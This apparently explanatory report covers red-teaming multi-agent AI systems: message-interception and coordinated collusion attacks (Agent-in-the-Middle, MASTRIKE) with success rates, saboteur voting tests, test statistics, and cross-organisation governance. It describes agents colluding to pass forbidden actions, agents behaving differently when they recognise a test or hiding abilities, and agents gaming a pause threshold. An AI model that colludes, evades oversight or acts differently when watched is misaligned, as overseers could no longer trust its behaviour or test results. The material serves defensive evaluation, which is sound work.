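|---|---|---|
| Chain of three agents | Second | 93.1% |
| Two-level tree | One on the lower level | 40.7% |
| Two-level tree | One on the upper level | 67.4% |
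| Three agents that all talk to one another | Second to speak | 43.9% |
| Three agents that all talk to one another | Last to speak | 95.3% |

A tester who intercepted only the second speaker's messages would have missed a much more dangerous position. Messages to agents that speak late or rank high in the group probably matter more because less discussion follows them.

He and colleagues also attacked two systems in which agents act as members of a software company. In MetaGPT, where the agents work in a chain, the attacker got unwanted code into the product in 76% to 100% of cases. In ChatDev, the attacker succeeded in 45% to 69% of cases through the two agents involved in programming, but never through the agents playing the chief executive and the product officer. He and colleagues attribute ChatDev's resistance to its rules, which fix the goal and output of each phase. But the chief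 executive and product officer agents also had no direct part in writing code, so the rules may explain only part of the difference.

Later work has made the attack subtler and used it to test defences. The attacker in *Attack the Messages, Not the Agents* (2025) learns to plan over several rounds while keeping each altered message close to the original. *To trust or not to trust* (2025) uses Agent-in-the-Middle to test a system for managing trust between agents, and counts how often the group refuses to answer. Agents sometimes refuse without an attack, so that count also needs a baseline from runs with no attack.

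### Choosing which agents to test together

Testing agents one at a time misses attacks that need two of them. Suppose a group has three agents, and an attack succeeds 60% of the time if agents 1 and 2 are both faulty, but never otherwise. All three agents would appear harmless if tested with only one faulty at a time.

The Shapley value, a method from game theory for dividing credit among members of a team, avoids this mistake. The tester imagines the agents becoming faulty one after another and records how much each one raises the attack's success rate. An agent's Shapley value is its average contribution over all possible orders:

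| Order | Agent 1 adds | Agent 2 adds | Agent 3 adds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 2, 3 | 0 | 0.6 | 0 |
| 1, 3, 2 | 0 | 0.6 | 0 |
| 2, 1, 3 | 0.6 | 0 | 0 |
| 2, 3, 1 | 0.6 | 0 | 0 |
| 3, 1, 2 | 0 | 0.6 | 0 |
| 3, 2, 1 | 0.6 | 0 | 0 |
| **Average** | **0.3** | **0.3** | **0** |

These values don't show how agents 1 and 2 work together. If either of them alone were enough for the attack to succeed 60% of the time, each would still score 0.3. The repair would be different, however. When the attack needs both agents, securing one stops it, but when either is enough, the shop has to secure both. To distinguish these cases, a tester can calculate the interaction between the two:

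- Interaction = success with both faulty − success with only agent 1 faulty − success with only agent 2 faulty + success with neither faulty

The result is 0.6 if the attack needs both agents and −0.6 (0.6 − 0.6 − 0.6 + 0) if either one alone is enough. In larger groups, the tester averages this figure over the different sets of other agents that could already be faulty.

*MASTRIKE* (Xu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) uses both numbers to decide which agents to attack together. It replaces the chosen agents' messages with coordinated false ones and counts how often the group takes a forbidden action. The method can test every set of agents in a group of six, which has 64 sets counting the empty one, but it relies on a sample in larger groups because twenty agents can form more than a million. A language model then writes attacks for the most promising set and revises them after each failed attempt.

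The tests used simulated companies in which several agents had to check sensitive actions. With two faulty agents allowed, the average success rates were:

| Attack | GPT-5.5 | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Claude Opus 4.7 |
|---|---|---|---|
| TAMAS | 2.3% | 15.3% | 0.0% |
| Agent-in-the-Middle | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| MASTRIKE | 55.6% | 51.0% | 61.8% |

A group can therefore resist every attack on a list of known attacks and still fail against a new one. The comparison favours MASTRIKE because Xu and colleagues built the test so that success required collusion, and they adapted the rival attacks themselves. The comparison also doesn't show whether Agent-in-the-Middle failed because of the newer models or the extra checks.

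Xu and colleagues developed the MASTRIKE attacks against Claude Opus 4.7 and then used them unchanged on the other two models, which had the same weakness. Low attack success rates can mislead. GPT-5.5 groups allowed only 15% of attempts at unauthorised deal approvals, but they also completed none of the legitimate deal tasks, so the low rate may reflect incompetence as much as caution.

One successful attack exposed a weak rule for combining checks. Someone using an unfamiliar device asked a simulated bank to reset a customer's password. Two faulty agents confirmed the customer's identity and vouched for the device. An honest agent flagged the activity as risky, but the group treated the other checks as sufficient and reset the password. A rule that sends any such warning to a human would have stopped the reset, though it would also let a faulty agent delay honest customers.

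### Human red teams and pilot runs

People can find weaknesses that scripts and searches don't cover, as Microsoft's red team did when it made up auditors to vouch for one another. They can also test the human parts of the system, for example by planting bad claims among the supervisor's cases.

A development team facing a deadline has little reason to look hard for problems. Reid and colleagues therefore recommend that red teams work independently or be rewarded for finding real faults. They also advise running a limited pilot between isolated tests and full deployment. The refund desk could start with claims under $50 and a daily spending cap. But a pilot often has more human supervision than the final system, so some failures may appear only after the extra supervisors leave.

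### Testing a decision process

Some researchers propose system-level safety evaluations that test a whole process, such as voting, peer review or fact-checking. These evaluations measure whether the process still works when agents attack it together, regardless of who fills the individual roles.

In a first experiment, ten agents invested shared resources over 30 rounds. They decided by direct vote, through elected representatives, or under a system that let them delegate their votes. The experimenters told between 0% and 90% of the agents to waste the resources while appearing reasonable. The groups broke down only when the share of saboteurs was very high.

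This is weak evidence that the voting rules were robust, because the saboteurs kept going back to cooperating despite their instructions. Before trusting a defence, a tester should check that the attacker actually attacks. At the refund desk, an assessor told to approve false claims should first be tested to confirm that it does so in nearly every case. If it approves only half of them, the vote has faced a much weaker attack than the tester intended.

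### Repairing the rules and keeping the tests

Every failure should become a test that the shop can repeat. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* does this by replacing a worker agent with a short program that always returns the same invented citation, then checking whether the group rejects it. A fixed fault makes results easier to compare, although the other agents may still respond differently on each run. For the silent assessor, the stored test might be:

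- **Setup:** One assessor never votes, 100 claims a day need a vote, and 30 other cases a day go to the supervisor.
- **Required result:** Every claim gets a decision within two days, and the desk pays no claim above $200 without approval.
- **When to run it:** After any change to the rules, the models, the tools or the agents' instructions.

The shop should run all its stored tests after each repair, since a fix for one rule can break another. It also needs to let the adaptive attacker search again, because a repair that blocks the stored attack may not block a slightly different one. The rarer the failures the shop wants to catch, the more clean runs it needs.

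### What developers report

Developers publish a system card with each major model, describing its abilities and safety tests. Anthropic's recent cards cover work in groups mainly as an ability. For example, Anthropic lists multi-agent orchestration among the capability tests for Claude Opus 5. The summary of agentic safety tests for Claude Mythos 5.1, which Anthropic released in September 2026, lists malicious use, influence operations and prompt injection. According to Mowshowitz's *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (2026), the agentic safety chapter of the November card also covers influence campaigns and prompt injection.

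These tests check whether a model resists misuse and planted instructions, but not whether a group's rules still work when some members are faulty. Anthropic published its experiments on collusion, conflict and trust between agents as separate research in August 2026. If every system card included such experiments, customers could compare models before choosing one for a group. But a developer can't test a refund desk's rules without knowing them, so the shop would still have to run its own stress test.

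## How far can a passed test be trusted, and who can test rules shared by several organisations?

Suppose the refund desk passes its stress test without a single failure. This result puts an upper limit on how often the desk fails, but the limit is higher than most people would expect. It also applies only to the agents, cases and attacks that the shop tested.

### What a clean set of runs rules out

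If the desk fails in a share *p* of cases, its chance of getting through *n* independent runs without a failure is (1 − *p*)^*n*. Statisticians usually set the upper limit at the failure rate that would make such a result only 5% likely:

- Upper limit at 95% confidence = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*)

| Runs without a failure | The true failure rate could still be |
|---|---|
| 10 | 26% |
| 60 | 4.9% |
| 300 | 1.0% |
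| 3,000 | 0.1% |

A desk that votes on 100 claims a day could pass all 60 runs and still get about five claims wrong every day. A single failure in the 60 runs raises the upper limit on the error rate to 7.7%. If the shop then repairs the rule, it has to start counting again, because the clean runs tested the old rule.

The formula assumes that the runs are independent. Suppose the 60 runs consist of 20 claims tried three times each, and results for the same claim have a correlation of 0.5. The three runs of each claim then count as 1.5 independent runs, by the formula used to reduce Kohli's nine judges to about two effective votes. The whole test counts as 30 independent runs, and the limit rises to 9.5%.

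The formula also assumes that the tester notices every failure. If the tester catches only half of them, 60 runs with no detected failures are consistent with a true failure rate of almost 10%. Many testers use a language model to grade the results, and the grader may make the same mistakes as the agents. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* cites a comparison of more than 350 models in which, when two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer about 60% of the time.

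### Attackers don't choose cases at random

These limits describe an average over the kinds of case in the test, whereas an attacker looks for the cases the desk handles worst. Suppose one claim in 200 contains a phrase that always fools the assessors. A test of 60 randomly chosen claims would miss the phrase 74% of the time, but an attacker who finds it can put it in every claim.

Attackers can also try repeatedly and learn from each failure. MASTRIKE does both, and it broke groups of agents that had withstood a fixed list of attacks. A tester can calculate a confidence limit for one attacker, but not for a method nobody has tried, however many tests they run.

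### How the test differs from deployment

Testers have to simplify because they can't test every combination of agent states. If each agent can be in any of ten states, five agents have 100,000 possible combinations and ten agents have ten billion. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* describes a wide gap between today's simplified simulations and what happens after deployment. Deciding where the system under test ends is also hard, because agents join and leave and their links change.

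Deployment can make a test out of date. For example, a booking agent may pass a test alongside a handful of others, then six months later be competing for scarce slots with dozens of agents that have adapted their strategies to one another.

A test with simulated stakes may make an agent look worse than it would be in real use, as Claude Fable 5's excuse for fixing prices suggests. It may also make the agent look better if the agent recognises the test. Replays of the UK AI Security Institute's incident have this second problem too.

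A tester can check for this by telling the agent in some runs that it is under evaluation and in others that it is live and unmonitored, while keeping everything else the same. A difference in behaviour is a warning, but finding none is weaker evidence, because the agent may ignore the statement and rely on other clues, such as customers with obviously invented names. One run can prove that an agent can cheat, but no practical number of runs can prove that it can't if it has a reason to hide the ability.

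A pass also stops applying when the model changes. The shop may not control when this happens, since many firms buy agents as a service. It could require its supplier to announce changes in advance. It could also store a set of claims with the agents' original decisions, then rerun the claims regularly to see whether the decisions change. The stored claims will become less typical over time, so the shop needs to add new ones.

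### Attacks designed by the defenders

Developers who test their own defence tend to try the attacks they had in mind when they built it. Ruan and Zhang (2026) acknowledge a limit of this kind in *AgentCity*, which proposes an economy for agents with different owners. The agents vote on rules, which software on a public blockchain then enforces. Humans judge disputes and penalise the owners of agents that misbehave. Agents vote by ranking all the proposals, and the system flags agents with unusually similar rankings to find hidden voting blocs.

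The planned experiment has 200 agents and 200 rounds. Halfway through, the experimenters add 15 hostile agents, five of which are told to submit identical rankings. Ruan and Zhang predict that the system will detect at least 80% of such blocs within two rounds of voting. But they call identical rankings "the maximally detectable case". A more careful bloc would agree only on its first choice and vary the rest. They plan to test looser blocs in a separate, exploratory analysis, and concede that a bloc that coordinates only in important votes might never be detected.

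The experiment is also too small to confirm the prediction. Ruan and Zhang plan ten runs, which they calculate would give an 80% chance of a statistically significant result if the system's true detection rate is 90%. But at the strict significance level they chose, a significant result would require the system to detect the bloc in all ten runs, which would happen only 35% of the time at that rate. Even ten detections out of ten would be compatible with missing 26% of blocs.

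The experiment does not test attacks on other parts of the design. It assumes that the four "clerk" agents, which register members, run debates, supply evidence and turn decisions into code, are all trustworthy. A program with fixed rules stands in for the human judges. An attacker might well start with the clerks, because they control which evidence the voters see.

When the paper appeared in April 2026, Ruan and Zhang were still running their experiments and had results only from small pilots with five agents. They deserve credit for publishing their predictions and the limits of their attacks beforehand, because many developers reveal neither. A stronger test would give an outside team full knowledge of the detector and pay it for every bloc the detector misses. The developers would then have to share design details they might prefer to keep confidential.

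### Who can test, see and change the rules

Outside testers need access, and when several organisations run the agents, no single one may be able to grant it. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems*, which the Gradient Institute wrote for the Australian government in August 2026, sorts deployments into three tiers by the governance that all the agents have in common:

| Tier | Who can test the whole system | Who can see the whole record | Who can change the shared rules |
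|---|---|---|---|
| One organisation governs every agent | That organisation | That organisation, if it joins up its logs | That organisation |
| Several organisations share agreed rules | The members together | Nobody, unless members combine their logs | The members by agreement, or a platform that sets the terms |
| No common authority | Nobody | Nobody | Nobody, although groups can adopt voluntary standards |

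The refund desk involves only one organisation as long as the shop runs every agent. The shop can then copy the whole group into a test environment, break parts of it and change the rule sheet the same day. It still has to check that people can follow its record, because the reasons for a decision may be spread over several agents' logs. The Gradient Institute suggests giving reviewers a sample of finished cases and measuring how accurately they can reconstruct what happened.

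The desk can leave this tier without anyone at the shop noticing. If a customer sends an AI agent to argue a claim, the group includes an agent the shop can't inspect or control. A test that used only claims written by people would no longer cover the desk's actual work.

Suppose a company authorises an agent to spend up to $20,000 on servers in an online marketplace. During the negotiation, the company realises it meant $10,000 and lowers the limit. The agent checked its authority only at the start, so it agrees to a price above the new limit. Once the seller has accepted, the company can't cancel the deal alone and has to use the marketplace's dispute process.

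The company can test part of this alone by lowering the limit halfway through a practice negotiation and seeing whether its agent checks again. But it can't learn on its own whether the seller's agent would respect a cancellation or whether the marketplace would stop the payment in time. Separate tests can also miss differences in meaning. If the buyer's agent treats "deadline" as the delivery date and the seller's agent treats it as the shipping date, each may pass its own firm's test, and the error appears only when the two agents deal with each other.

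The Gradient Institute recommends that the organisations' shared agreement require joint tests in a common environment. Without one, a company can test its agent against imitations of the other companies' agents, but the result depends on how well the company guesses what those agents are like.

Members may also lack a reason to look for some failures. When selling agents collude, their owners profit at the customers' expense, so a seller that tests for collusion may find a fault it would prefer to keep. The agreement has to make this test compulsory, or the marketplace has to run it. A marketplace may also need to keep some rules secret. For example, if members knew exactly how much demand would trigger an automatic pause in trading, their agents could stay just below that level. Members can't test a secret rule themselves, so they have to rely on the operator or an independent auditor.

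Members also need to cooperate to produce a complete record. Each member can sign the log of its own agents' actions, and a shared identity system can link the logs. A signature shows that a member vouches for its log and makes later changes detectable, but it doesn't prove that the log was accurate when signed.

On the open internet, an agent may meet others whose owners, abilities and aims are unknown. Its organisation can ask a red team to play a hostile stranger, or to play the agent's own model and try to break out of its restrictions. These tests show how well one agent is protected, but they can't show how a whole population of agents will behave. No one has the authority to order a joint test, or to stop every agent if something goes wrong.

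An organisation can respond by restricting what its agent may do, or by dealing only with agents that follow the same voluntary standards. The second option keeps the agent more useful but requires a trusted body to issue identities to agents. Let's Encrypt does a similar job for websites by issuing free security certificates automatically, but no comparable body exists yet for agents.

The evidence for these tiers is uneven. The Gradient Institute based its report on published research and conversations with selected firms. Those firms seldom connect agents from different parts of their business, let alone agents from different companies, so much of the report's account of the second and third tiers comes from simulations, theory and analogies with human markets.

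### Can responsibility always add up to 100%?

If a shared rule fails, somebody has to pay for the harm and repair the rule. Tibebu and Shemtaga (2026), in *The Accountability Horizon*, argue that when AI agents are very autonomous, it may be impossible to divide all the responsibility fairly among the participants. They set four conditions for a fair division:

- Only participants who helped cause the outcome bear responsibility.
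- Nobody's share exceeds the probability with which they could foresee the outcome.
- At least one participant bears a substantial share.
- The shares add up to 100%.

When people and AI agents respond to one another in a loop, none of them can fully predict the outcome, because each one's behaviour depends on the others'. For example, an intake agent might propose refunds, a payment agent might adjust its checks to those proposals, and a human supervisor's reactions might influence the next proposals.

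Tibebu and Shemtaga measure an agent's autonomy by multiplying two fractions: how often it acts outside what a human would approve, and how much of what it believes its human supervisor can't infer. Let *A* be the lowest such figure among the agents in these loops, and *k* the number of participants in the smallest loop. They argue that nobody in the loop can foresee certain outcomes with a probability above 1 − *A*. The shares can then reach 100% only if

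- *k* × (1 − *A*) ≥ 1, or equivalently *A* ≤ 1 − 1/*k*.

With three participants, the threshold for *A* is about 0.67. In one example, a group of trading agents has an *A* of 0.62. Each participant can bear up to 38% of the responsibility, or about 114% in total, so all of it can be divided among them. If *A* rises to 0.70, each can bear at most 30%, and 10% is left over. When people review the agents' work but the agents don't react to the reviews, there is no loop and the problem doesn't arise.

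One step in the proof is weak, because being unable to predict the other participants doesn't mean being unable to foresee the outcome. If nine out of ten such loops end in an overpayment, everyone can foresee an overpayment with 90% probability, even if no one can predict what the individual agents will do. The limit of 1 − *A* therefore needs a further assumption, such as that the outcome was unlikely beforehand.

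The second condition can also be challenged. A driver who knowingly takes a 10% risk of hitting someone may be fully responsible if they do hit someone, so a share of responsibility need not match a probability. The condition would also reward ignorance, because a company that tests less foresees less and would bear a smaller share. Courts avoid this by asking what someone should have foreseen. They can also hold each of several defendants liable for all of an indivisible harm. Tibebu and Shemtaga acknowledge this legal practice and note that the impossibility no longer holds if a group can bear responsibility collectively.

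Their theorem also makes it easier to reach 100% by counting responsibility borne by AI agents, which can't pay compensation. If only people's responsibility counted, and the limit on foresight stayed the same, a loop with one human would fall short of 100% whenever *A* was above zero.

The theorem also assumes that the links between participants stay fixed and that their reactions settle into a single stable pattern. Tibebu and Shemtaga checked their formulas on 3,000 randomly generated systems, which shows that the calculations are consistent with one another. They chose the autonomy figures in their examples rather than measuring them in real systems, so nobody can yet say how many deployed groups are above the threshold.

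Organisations that share rules still face the problem this argument identifies. If they wait until something goes wrong, each can plausibly say that it couldn't have foreseen what the others' agents would do. They can avoid this by deciding beforehand who will bear the penalties. *AgentCity*, for example, links every agent to a human owner who bears them. This abandons the foresight condition, and owners may find it unfair, but it ensures that someone is responsible for any harm.

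### What NIST and OWASP require

Standards could make tests of shared rules routine, but the two best-known efforts haven't done so. In February 2026, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) launched its AI Agent Standards Initiative. According to ANSI's *NIST Launches AI Agent Standards Initiative* (2026), the work covers industry-led standards, open-source protocols, and research into agent security and identity.

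The law firm Pillsbury expects the AI Agent Standards Initiative to cover interaction between agents from different vendors and methods for testing agents' performance, resilience and security. Those methods could cover a group's voting or escalation rules, or they could cover only individual agents. Digital Policy Alert's *Center for AI Standards and Innovation announced AI Agent Standards Initiative* (2026) lists the initiative as "under deliberation". The launch began a programme of work but didn't require anyone to test rules or components.

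OWASP, a non-profit that publishes security guidance, released a Top 10 list of risks for agentic applications for 2026. The Gradient Institute lists it among guidance for single agents, but credits OWASP with recognising that attackers could exploit differences in meaning between organisations' agents. Developers can use the list to choose attacks for a stress test, but it is voluntary and doesn't oblige them to test components or the rules between them.

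Contracts can fill some of this gap before standards do. Pillsbury suggests that NIST's work may eventually influence what buyers demand from suppliers. A buyer can already ask how many independent runs a supplier carried out, which model versions it tested, what the attacker was allowed to do and who designed the attacks. But one supplier can't provide a joint test, because that also needs the other organisations' agents. The marketplace or the group of members would have to make participation a condition of joining.
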